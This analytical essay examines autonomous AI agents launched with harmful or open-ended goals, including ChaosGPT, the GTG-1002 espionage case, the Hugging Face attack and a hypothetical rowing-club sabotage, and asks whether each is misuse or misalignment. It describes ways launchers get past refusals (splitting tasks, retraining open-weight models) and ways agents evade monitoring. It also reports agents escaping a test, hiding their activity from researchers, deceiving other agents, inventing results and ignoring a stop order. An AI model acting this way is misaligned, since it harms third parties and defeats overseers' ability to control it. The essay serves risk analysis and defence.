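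None of these tests asked an agent to destroy humanity. Most current commercial models would probably refuse if asked as bluntly as ChaosGPT's launcher asked. But GTG-1002 got Claude to work on espionage by presenting each job as routine security testing, and someone could disguise a worse goal in the same way. A person or program would then have to keep dividing the goal into harmless-looking pieces, which is harder if the launcher has walked away.

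### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models do refuse some requests. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, had the highest refusal rate in AgentHarm, 88.3%. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), five open-weight chat models complied with 14.7% of harmful requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of those about designing surveillance. But these figures are for models as their developers released them. Anyone who has the weights can train a model further until it stops refusing, without the developer seeing it. People have shared such altered versions for years, and a launcher who knows about them will have little trouble getting a model to accept the goal.

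Such a launcher gives up some capability, though perhaps not much. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks based on known software flaws, ranging from explaining a flaw to writing a working attack. Five of the seven commercial models refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they completed 59 to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check, more than any commercial model did. They led partly because the commercial models refused, so the results don't show that they were better at hacking, but they do show what a launcher can get from a model that no company can switch off.

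Commercial models can be well ahead when they cooperate, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in Palisade's replication tests. Rough estimates of the general lag have ranged from a few months to about a year. The lag is therefore a delay, during which defenders can use the stronger models to prepare. Keeping a strong model private doesn't necessarily extend the delay. Saebo and colleagues note that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and that OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which was about as good, to the public.

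Lag estimates don't measure how capable an agent would have to be to succeed. Surviving for months while governments hunt for every copy is far harder than attacking known flaws in an isolated test, and making a pathogen with stolen robots is far harder still. If today's best models are nowhere near good enough, a launcher's model that is six months behind them isn't either.

### Skill, stronger defenders and the cost of computing

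One objection is that people who want to kill everyone are rarely good at complicated projects. Planning an attack takes patience and usually help, and an enraged person may have neither. If willing people were only a tenth as likely as others to be able to launch a suitable agent, the 9.5% in the calculation would fall to about 1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI lowers the skill required, and cite Aum Shinrikyo, which they describe as having limited expertise. This understates Aum's expertise. Its members had both skill and murderous intent, and their biological attacks still failed, so the case better supports the objection. The worry is that an AI could have told them what they were doing wrong. The October hacker gave only brief instructions, which shows how much skill an agent can already supply for computer attacks, although whoever installed and ran that system was presumably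 not a beginner.

A second objection is that by the time a lone launcher can download a dangerous model, governments and large companies should have better ones, and many more of them. Bengio's scenario is much less frightening if the rogue AI faces many AI systems at least as strong as itself. Bengio agrees that safe systems could help with defence, but he is most concerned about a sudden algorithmic advance that puts one system far ahead of all the others. The people who had that system would most likely work at a leading laboratory, so his reply is a better argument for watching laboratory staff than for worrying about hobbyists.

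Hendrycks and colleagues reply that having the better AI may not help if attack is easier than defence, and this reply does apply to hobbyists. Power grids and water systems often run old software that operators can't update without interrupting service, so known flaws stay unfixed for years. A new pathogen could spread faster than anyone could develop a treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. The objection is therefore persuasive for well-maintained computers but much weaker for a rural water plant or the human immune system.

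Defenders may also be unable to use their best tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues recount that when Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help with its response, they refused some of the work, and the company switched to open-weight models. Refusals meant to stop attackers hindered a victim, and the kind of model that worries people most was useful for defence.

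Agents also need computing power, which costs money. An agent could steal money or hijack machines, but a capable model would still need powerful chips. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare such chips to uranium, a scarce material that governments can track, and propose recording where high-end chips are and building location checks into them. If a scarcity of chips can hold back terrorists, it should also hold back an escaped agent, at least until capable enough models run on ordinary hardware.

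### Account bans, identity checks and host monitoring

Banning an account cuts off every agent that reaches a commercial model through it, but the developer may notice only after break-ins have happened, as with GTG-1002. A banned launcher can also open a new account or move to another company, and a ban doesn't stop agents that run on open-weight models.

European rules put most of the responsibility for such measures on developers. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU's AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive measures to prevent it. A developer that follows the code still cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

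Identity checks would require people to show who they are before using a powerful model or renting a large server. They would probably deter pranksters and help investigators find a launcher afterwards. Bostrom argues that the threat of getting caught can't stop everyone in the apocalyptic residual, because some of them don't care what happens to them. He sees more promise in screening during the early years of a dangerous technology, when only a small group of specialists can use it. A check also has to establish that the documents belong to the person presenting them, and even then it would pass a launcher with a real passport and a clean record. Hendrycks and colleagues list validating customer information among the problems that technical fixes alone won't solve.

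Host monitoring reaches further, because a company that owns a server can shut it down whatever model is running there. A sudden burst of outgoing attacks, or one customer opening dozens of servers overnight, might reveal an agent. An agent that works slowly and pays its bills is much harder to detect, and the sealed processors that Spore.fun used would hide its contents even from the host. No hosting company monitors a computer at home. If a machine is hijacked, only its owner is likely to notice, and the owner may see only a slow computer and a higher electricity bill.

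## Misuse, misalignment or both

The owner of a hijacked computer can wipe it without knowing whether to blame the agent or the person who launched it, but preventing the next attack is harder without that knowledge. Experts also classify the same case differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) placed ChaosGPT under malicious use, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) placed it under loss of control.

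Hendrycks hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because the two papers sort risks differently. The 2023 overview classifies the causes of catastrophic risks as intentional, structural, accidental or internal to the AI system. The risk from ChaosGPT had an intentional cause, because its launcher deliberately gave it a destructive goal. *Superintelligence Strategy* sorts risks by the threat a government would face, which may be a rival state, a terrorist or an AI system that nobody controls. It says people can lose control structurally, by accident, or because someone unleashes an AI to do harm. An agent like ChaosGPT could have both a malicious cause and an uncontrolled result, but each paper classifies it by only one of these.

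### How other schemes classify a launched agent

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort risks partly by who has bad intent, because a hostile person and a hostile AI call for different defences. In their scheme, misuse means that a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment means that the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while harm it causes unknowingly counts as a mistake.

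They define "knowing" very broadly, to include any reason for the harm that lies in the model or its training, even one the model couldn't put into words. They exclude reasons that lie in circumstances nobody told the model about. For example, an AI might make a normally funny joke about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

Taken literally, these definitions put many launched agents in both categories. A model that starts work on an order to destroy humanity has all the information it needs and is acting against its developer's wishes. If ChaosGPT had done real damage, this would have been both misuse by its launcher and misalignment in its model. GTG-1002's agents are harder to classify because the spies told them they were testing defences. The harm therefore depended on facts the agents didn't have, as with the joke at the funeral, though a more suspicious model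 might have worked out the truth.

Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap and that many real scenarios will be mixtures, but they don't apply their definitions to agents deliberately launched with destructive or open-ended goals. They give the example of a hacker attacking critical infrastructure with an AI's help as misuse, and of a misaligned AI recruiting a malicious person to help it steal its own weights as a mixture.

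Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, ask about the intentions of whoever created the technology. They sort harms to whole societies with a series of questions:

1. Did a unified group create the technology? If not, responsibility is diffuse.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
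4. Did they intend harm? If not, they showed wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If so, it is state weaponisation, and otherwise criminal weaponisation.

ChaosGPT did too little damage to fit any of Critch and Russell's categories, but a successful version could fit several, depending on who counts as its creator. If the creator is Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT to run businesses, the harm would be "bigger than expected", a category that includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. If the creator is the person who modified the program, chose its goals and launched it, the harm would be criminal weaponisation, provided that this person intended the harm. OpenAI might count as wilfully indifferent if it expected such uses and released the model anyway.

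This scheme accounts for the agent's own choices only as surprises to its creators. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that *TASRA* doesn't consider how many people were involved in a catastrophe and doesn't explicitly consider omnicide. Both omissions would matter if one person launched an agent to kill everyone.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) combined earlier schemes into one database. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They coded most of these by what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. They attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and put 21% under "other".

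A launched agent probably belongs under "other", which covers harm arising from interaction between people and AI. But "other" also covers risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified, so it wouldn't distinguish a well-documented joint cause from a vague description. The intent category counts harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but doesn't specify whose goal. If an agent picks a harmful method that its launcher never considered, the harm may be expected from the agent's side but not from the launcher's.

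Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify how people and AI systems cause harm together, and say that earlier schemes rarely explained this either. Their separate list of harms by subject is better suited to these cases because a risk can appear in more than one category. A deliberately launched agent could be listed under both malicious use and AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones.

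### Three arguments about a destructive launch

The argument for calling a destructive launch misuse is short:

1. Using an AI system to bring about harm that one intends is misuse.
2. The launcher intended harm and used the agent to bring it about.
3. Therefore, the launch was misuse.

One might object that a burglar decides where to put the crowbar, whereas an agent chooses its own steps, so the launcher didn't really "use" it to do what it did. But people who pay others to commit crimes rarely choose the steps either, and nobody thinks this makes them innocent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise holds that misuse requires no departure from the user's wishes. The user supplies the harmful objective, and the AI changes what the user can accomplish:

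*user's effective capability = f(user's own capability, AI's capability, outside access)*

The function has no numerical values, and it allows for cases where AI doesn't help. It describes GTG-1002 well, since those spies used agents to do more of what they already did. It is a worse description of an agent that keeps running for months after its launcher has lost interest, because that agent no longer has a user to assist.

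Misuse explains less of the harm as the harm moves away from what the launcher wanted. Suppose a man pays a teenager to break a shop window and the teenager burns the shop down. The man shares the blame because he sent the teenager there, but he didn't intend a fire, so misuse doesn't fully explain it.

The argument for misalignment starts with the developer:

1. The developer intended the model to refuse goals like this one.
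2. A model aligned with that intent would have refused.
3. This model accepted the goal and pursued it.
4. Therefore, the model was misaligned with its developer's intent.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the second premise some support. According to the paper, alignment training is likely to make an agent refuse a malicious principal (the person it acts for) in many cases, but the principal can then try to jailbreak the agent or trick it into complying.

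That possibility is also the main difficulty for the argument, because a model could share its developer's aims and still help a launcher who lied well enough. The argument can still hold if it is limited to models that had enough information to recognise the goal as harmful. It would then apply to ChaosGPT, but perhaps not to GTG-1002.

Open-weight models are a problem for the first premise, because a launcher who retrains one until it stops refusing has taken over part of the developer's job. The retrained model does exactly what the launcher wanted, though not what the original developer wanted. Calling it misaligned for that reason gives the developer little to act on, since the refusals worked until the launcher removed them.

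The argument that it was both treats each failure as necessary:

1. Without the launcher's destructive goal, the harm would not have happened.
2. If the model had refused the goal, the harm would not have happened either.
3. A full explanation names every failure that was necessary for the harm.
4. Therefore, misuse and misalignment both belong in the explanation.

Electricity was also necessary, but the third premise excludes it because the power company didn't fail at anything. The second premise is easier to dispute, because a skilled launcher might have done the same damage by hand, and almost any launcher could have switched to a model that complied.

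Launchers often could not practically have done the work by hand, and the October hacker is one example. The objection that they could have switched models is stronger, because any one model's compliance may not have been necessary. The harm still required at least one capable model to comply. The failure then belongs to developers as a group, and a single company that improves its refusals may only send the launcher to another company's model.

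"Both" is a fair label when a launcher means harm and the model has enough information to recognise it, as long as it is clear that the model was misaligned with its *developer's* intent. "Misuse" alone fits better if the launcher deceived the model or trained its refusals away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly treats misuse and autonomous misalignment as separate mechanisms that can coexist.

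### One agent in four stages

An agent can move between these categories during a single run. Suppose a rowing club expels a man who still has the password to its website. He gives the password to an agent and tells it to ruin the club's summer regatta. The agent runs on a commercial model whose developer trained it to refuse sabotage and to stop when a user tells it to, but the training fails and the agent accepts the task.

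On Monday the agent deletes the list of entries, as the man intended. On Tuesday it emails the safety-boat company in the club's name to cancel the boats. The man wanted to embarrass the club and had never considered that someone might drown. When he finds out on Wednesday, he panics and orders the agent to stop. The agent notes that the regatta is still going ahead, treats his message as an obstacle and emails the caterers. On Thursday it reads a message about the under-12s' race, abandons the goal and rebooks the boats.

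| What the agent does | Compared with the launcher's intent | Compared with the developer's intent |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the entries | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Cancels the safety boats | Intended end, unintended means | Misaligned |
| Ignores the order to stop | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Abandons the goal | Misaligned with his original order, though he now wants the same thing | Aligned, at least in stopping |

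Monday is plain misuse, because the agent does what its launcher wants, though not what its developer wants. Tuesday is still misuse, because he intended to harm the club, but the agent has now chosen a danger he didn't want. By Wednesday he no longer intends any harm. His original misuse started the trouble and he is still to blame for it, but it continues because the agent defies him.

Thursday is the strangest case. The agent finally does what the man wants, but not because he asked. The developer would be glad that the agent stopped, but might be less pleased that it then used the club's name again without anyone's permission, this time to repair the damage. An agent that drops a bad goal on its own judgement might also drop a good one, so developers have reason to prefer an agent that simply refuses at the start over one that changes its mind on the fourth day.

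### A launcher who wants nobody to be able to stop it

Now suppose the man who launched the agent had expected to lose his nerve, so his first message told it to ignore every later order to stop, including his own. When he orders it to stop on Wednesday and it ignores him, it is following his original instruction. Measuring alignment against "the launcher's intent" is then ambiguous, even with only one launcher, unless we specify which day's intent counts. His intent on the first day explains why the agent behaves as it does, but his intent on Wednesday matters for recall, because that is when he tries to stop the agent and can't.

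If he had also arranged for the agent to copy itself to machines that nobody could find, the result could have been a loss of control that he intended. Shah and colleagues include "unintended, active loss of control" under misalignment, which doesn't cover an intended loss of control, at least from the launcher's side. *Superintelligence Strategy* explicitly allows for an intended one. Because an agent can follow its launcher's instructions perfectly and still be impossible for anyone to recall, its escape is weak evidence that it disobeyed.

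The student who throws away her server's password also wants an agent that no one can stop, but she means no harm. She has been reckless with other people's safety without misusing the model, though that distinction may matter little to the people her agent affects.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. It was testing how well its models could hack. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that two models left their confined test environment, which their developers hadn't anticipated, then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

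CBS News' *What is an “AI swarm,” and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* counts individual agents instead of models. Roughly 1,200 agents divided up the work and hid evidence of their activity from the researchers. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

OpenAI both developed and launched the agents, so the usual question of whose intent to use does not arise. The agents departed from OpenAI's intent. Their attempt to hide also makes it harder to call the attack an innocent mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, since an agent that conceals its work presumably has some representation that researchers would object.

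METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. That suggests they were still working on the test OpenAI had given them, using methods OpenAI had tried to rule out, and not acting out of hostility toward Hugging Face.

OpenAI's decisions contributed to the incident. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told CBS News that the company had removed the models' usual guardrails for the test. The test required hacking, so a refusal to hack couldn't have protected Hugging Face. The agents went wrong in choosing a real company as the target. One could also call the incident an organisational accident, since the test environment failed to contain the agents.

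About 500 of the agents didn't join the attack. Some urged others to accept "permadeath", apparently a permanent end to their run, even though that meant failing their task. If all of the agents ran on the same two models, "misaligned" describes how often a model behaves badly under certain conditions more than it describes a fixed trait of every copy.

The incident wasn't unique to OpenAI. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three websites during testing. OpenAI's ability to shut down its agents was also weaker than it looked, because a company can't stop its agents until it knows they need stopping. By OpenAI's account, it traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

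### The cases compared

No single label separates the cases as clearly as the four questions from the beginning, which cover the launcher's wishes, the agent's goal, its unprompted actions and recall.

| Case | What did the launcher want? | What goal did the agent receive? | What did it do unprompted? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Unknown, probably entertainment | Destroy humanity, and four related goals | Tried to deceive its helper agent | The launcher or OpenAI |
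| MJ Rathbun | Bug fixes, by the launcher's account | Fix scientific software, with a combative character file | Probably researched and attacked a volunteer | The launcher, who left it running for six days |
| Spore.fun and Automaton | Agents that pay their own way | Earn money, survive and reproduce | Nothing seriously harmful on record | Developers or hosts, though perhaps not the launcher |
| GTG-1002 | Secrets | Small jobs disguised as security tests | Invented some results | The spies or Anthropic |
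| The October hacker | Lasting access to shops' systems | Break into online shops | Chose its own ways in | Apparently the hacker |
| Palisade's chain of copies | A measurement | Break into a server and install a copy | Nothing reported beyond its choice of methods | The researchers |
| Hugging Face attack | A test of hacking ability | Complete a hacking test | Left the test environment and attacked a real company | OpenAI, once it found out |

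Two further questions help show where the harm came from: whether it would still have occurred if a benign launcher had given the same agent an honest task, and whether it would still have occurred if the agent had only followed its instructions. For projects that have done little or no damage, the questions apply to the harm people fear.

| Case | Harm with a benign launcher? | Harm if the agent had only followed instructions? |
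|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | No | Yes, if it had been capable |
| MJ Rathbun | Yes, if the launcher's account is true | Probably not |
| Spore.fun and Automaton | Possibly | Depends on the rules |
| GTG-1002 | No | Yes |
| The October hacker | No | Yes |
| Palisade's method in criminal hands | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | No |

In the criminal cases, the harm depended on who launched the agents. If an honest security company had launched the October agents, they would have tested shops that had asked for it. More obedient agents would have harmed GTG-1002's targets more, because the spies would have wasted less time on passwords the agents had invented. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, had a benign launcher and would not have happened if the agents had stayed inside the test.

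Some harms require both a malicious launcher and an agent that does more than it was asked. The fired baker's agent left eleven people unpaid because the baker had a grudge and the agent decided, unasked, to close the payroll account. Replacing either one would have spared the employees, so "both" is the most accurate answer in that case. When the harm could happen even with a well-meaning launcher and an obedient agent, the instruction itself is probably at fault. For example, an office manager might tell an agent to delete all files older than five years, and it might delete the only copy of the lease.

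It is unclear whether MJ Rathbun's case was misuse, misalignment or both, because the answer depends on its character file. If its instructions were to fix bugs, attacking Shambaugh was a departure from them. If they also included "Don't stand down", the agent was arguably following them too zealously. Survival goals pose a similar problem, because an agent told to stay alive can use almost any method and still be following instructions. Automaton's rules do forbid fraud, so an automaton that sold fake reviews would be disobeying them, unless its launcher had deleted those rules first.

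Rathbun and the Hugging Face attack also count against a prediction in *AI Agents and the Law*, which argued in 2025 that an agent with a non-malicious objective was increasingly unlikely to find and carry out a plan that overtly harmed anyone. People run so many agents that two cases can't refute a claim about likelihood, but they do show that a harmless objective is a poor reason to leave an agent unmonitored.

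### What the label changes in prevention

Critch and Russell argue that a classification of AI disasters is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They give the example of sorting disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number, which would cover every case without making anyone safer.

Labelling a case as misuse directs attention to people. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for such requests, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and guarding the weights against theft. They would also like to remove dangerous capabilities from models altogether, but say this has so far proved technically elusive. For misalignment, they recommend better supervision during training. In case that fails, they also recommend that operators treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting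 its access and monitoring its actions.

Choosing the wrong set of safeguards can leave the problem unsolved. Vetting users wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI would have passed its own check. Monitoring an agent as an untrusted insider requires an operator who wants to contain it, and the October hacker can't be expected to want that. A developer can monitor the agent instead, but only if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

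For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues suggest combining measures against misuse and misalignment. That is sensible, but some measures conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists training AI systems to refuse harmful requests as a manageable technical task for malicious use, and researching ways to make current AIs follow instructions as one for loss of control. The paper classifies an agent told to survive and spread under loss of control, yet making that agent follow instructions better would make it more dangerous. The paper does say that such technical tasks are only a small part of the problem.

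To reduce the danger that better alignment leads to catastrophic misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour robust models, control methods that don't rely on the model's good behaviour and, above all, good governance.

Open-weight models need a defence that the launcher can't remove. Critch and Russell describe one possibility, using the example of a program that describes pictures. Its developer wants it to refuse pictures of people, so a separate check screens each picture first. A hacker could remove the check, so the developer would scramble the whole program in a way that preserves what it does but prevents anyone from taking it apart. Cryptographers have theoretical methods for this, but Critch and Russell judged them in 2023 to be too inefficient for practical use.

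Even a practical version would work only as well as the check. Recognising that forty ordinary computing tasks add up to an attack is much harder than recognising a person in a photograph, and GTG-1002 relied on that difficulty.

Other defences work without classifying a case as misuse, misalignment or both. Up-to-date software makes a server harder to break into, whether the agent is following a criminal's instructions or disregarding an engineer's. The 2023 overview recommends research on detecting unusual behaviour even when an attacker is trying to disguise it, which could also catch either kind of agent. These measures are especially valuable against anonymous launchers, because their intentions may never become known.

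### Why the label does not settle liability

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed, The Straits Times reports. He says the company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Someone who orders an agent to break in would easily meet that standard, but someone who carelessly leaves an agent running might not. Civil cases require less proof. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah says some people want companies to pay whenever an agent they deploy breaks out and causes damage, while others would first ask whether the company was negligent. Under either approach, a company could be liable for damage caused by a misaligned agent, even if nobody intended harm.

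Under California's AB 316, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to an opinion piece on Common Dreams, a progressive news site. They aren't automatically liable, because they can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault was theirs. In California, the man expelled from the rowing club couldn't escape a lawsuit by saying that the agent had cancelled the safety boats by itself. He could argue that he didn't foresee the cancellation, but he had told the agent to ruin a regatta and let it choose the method.
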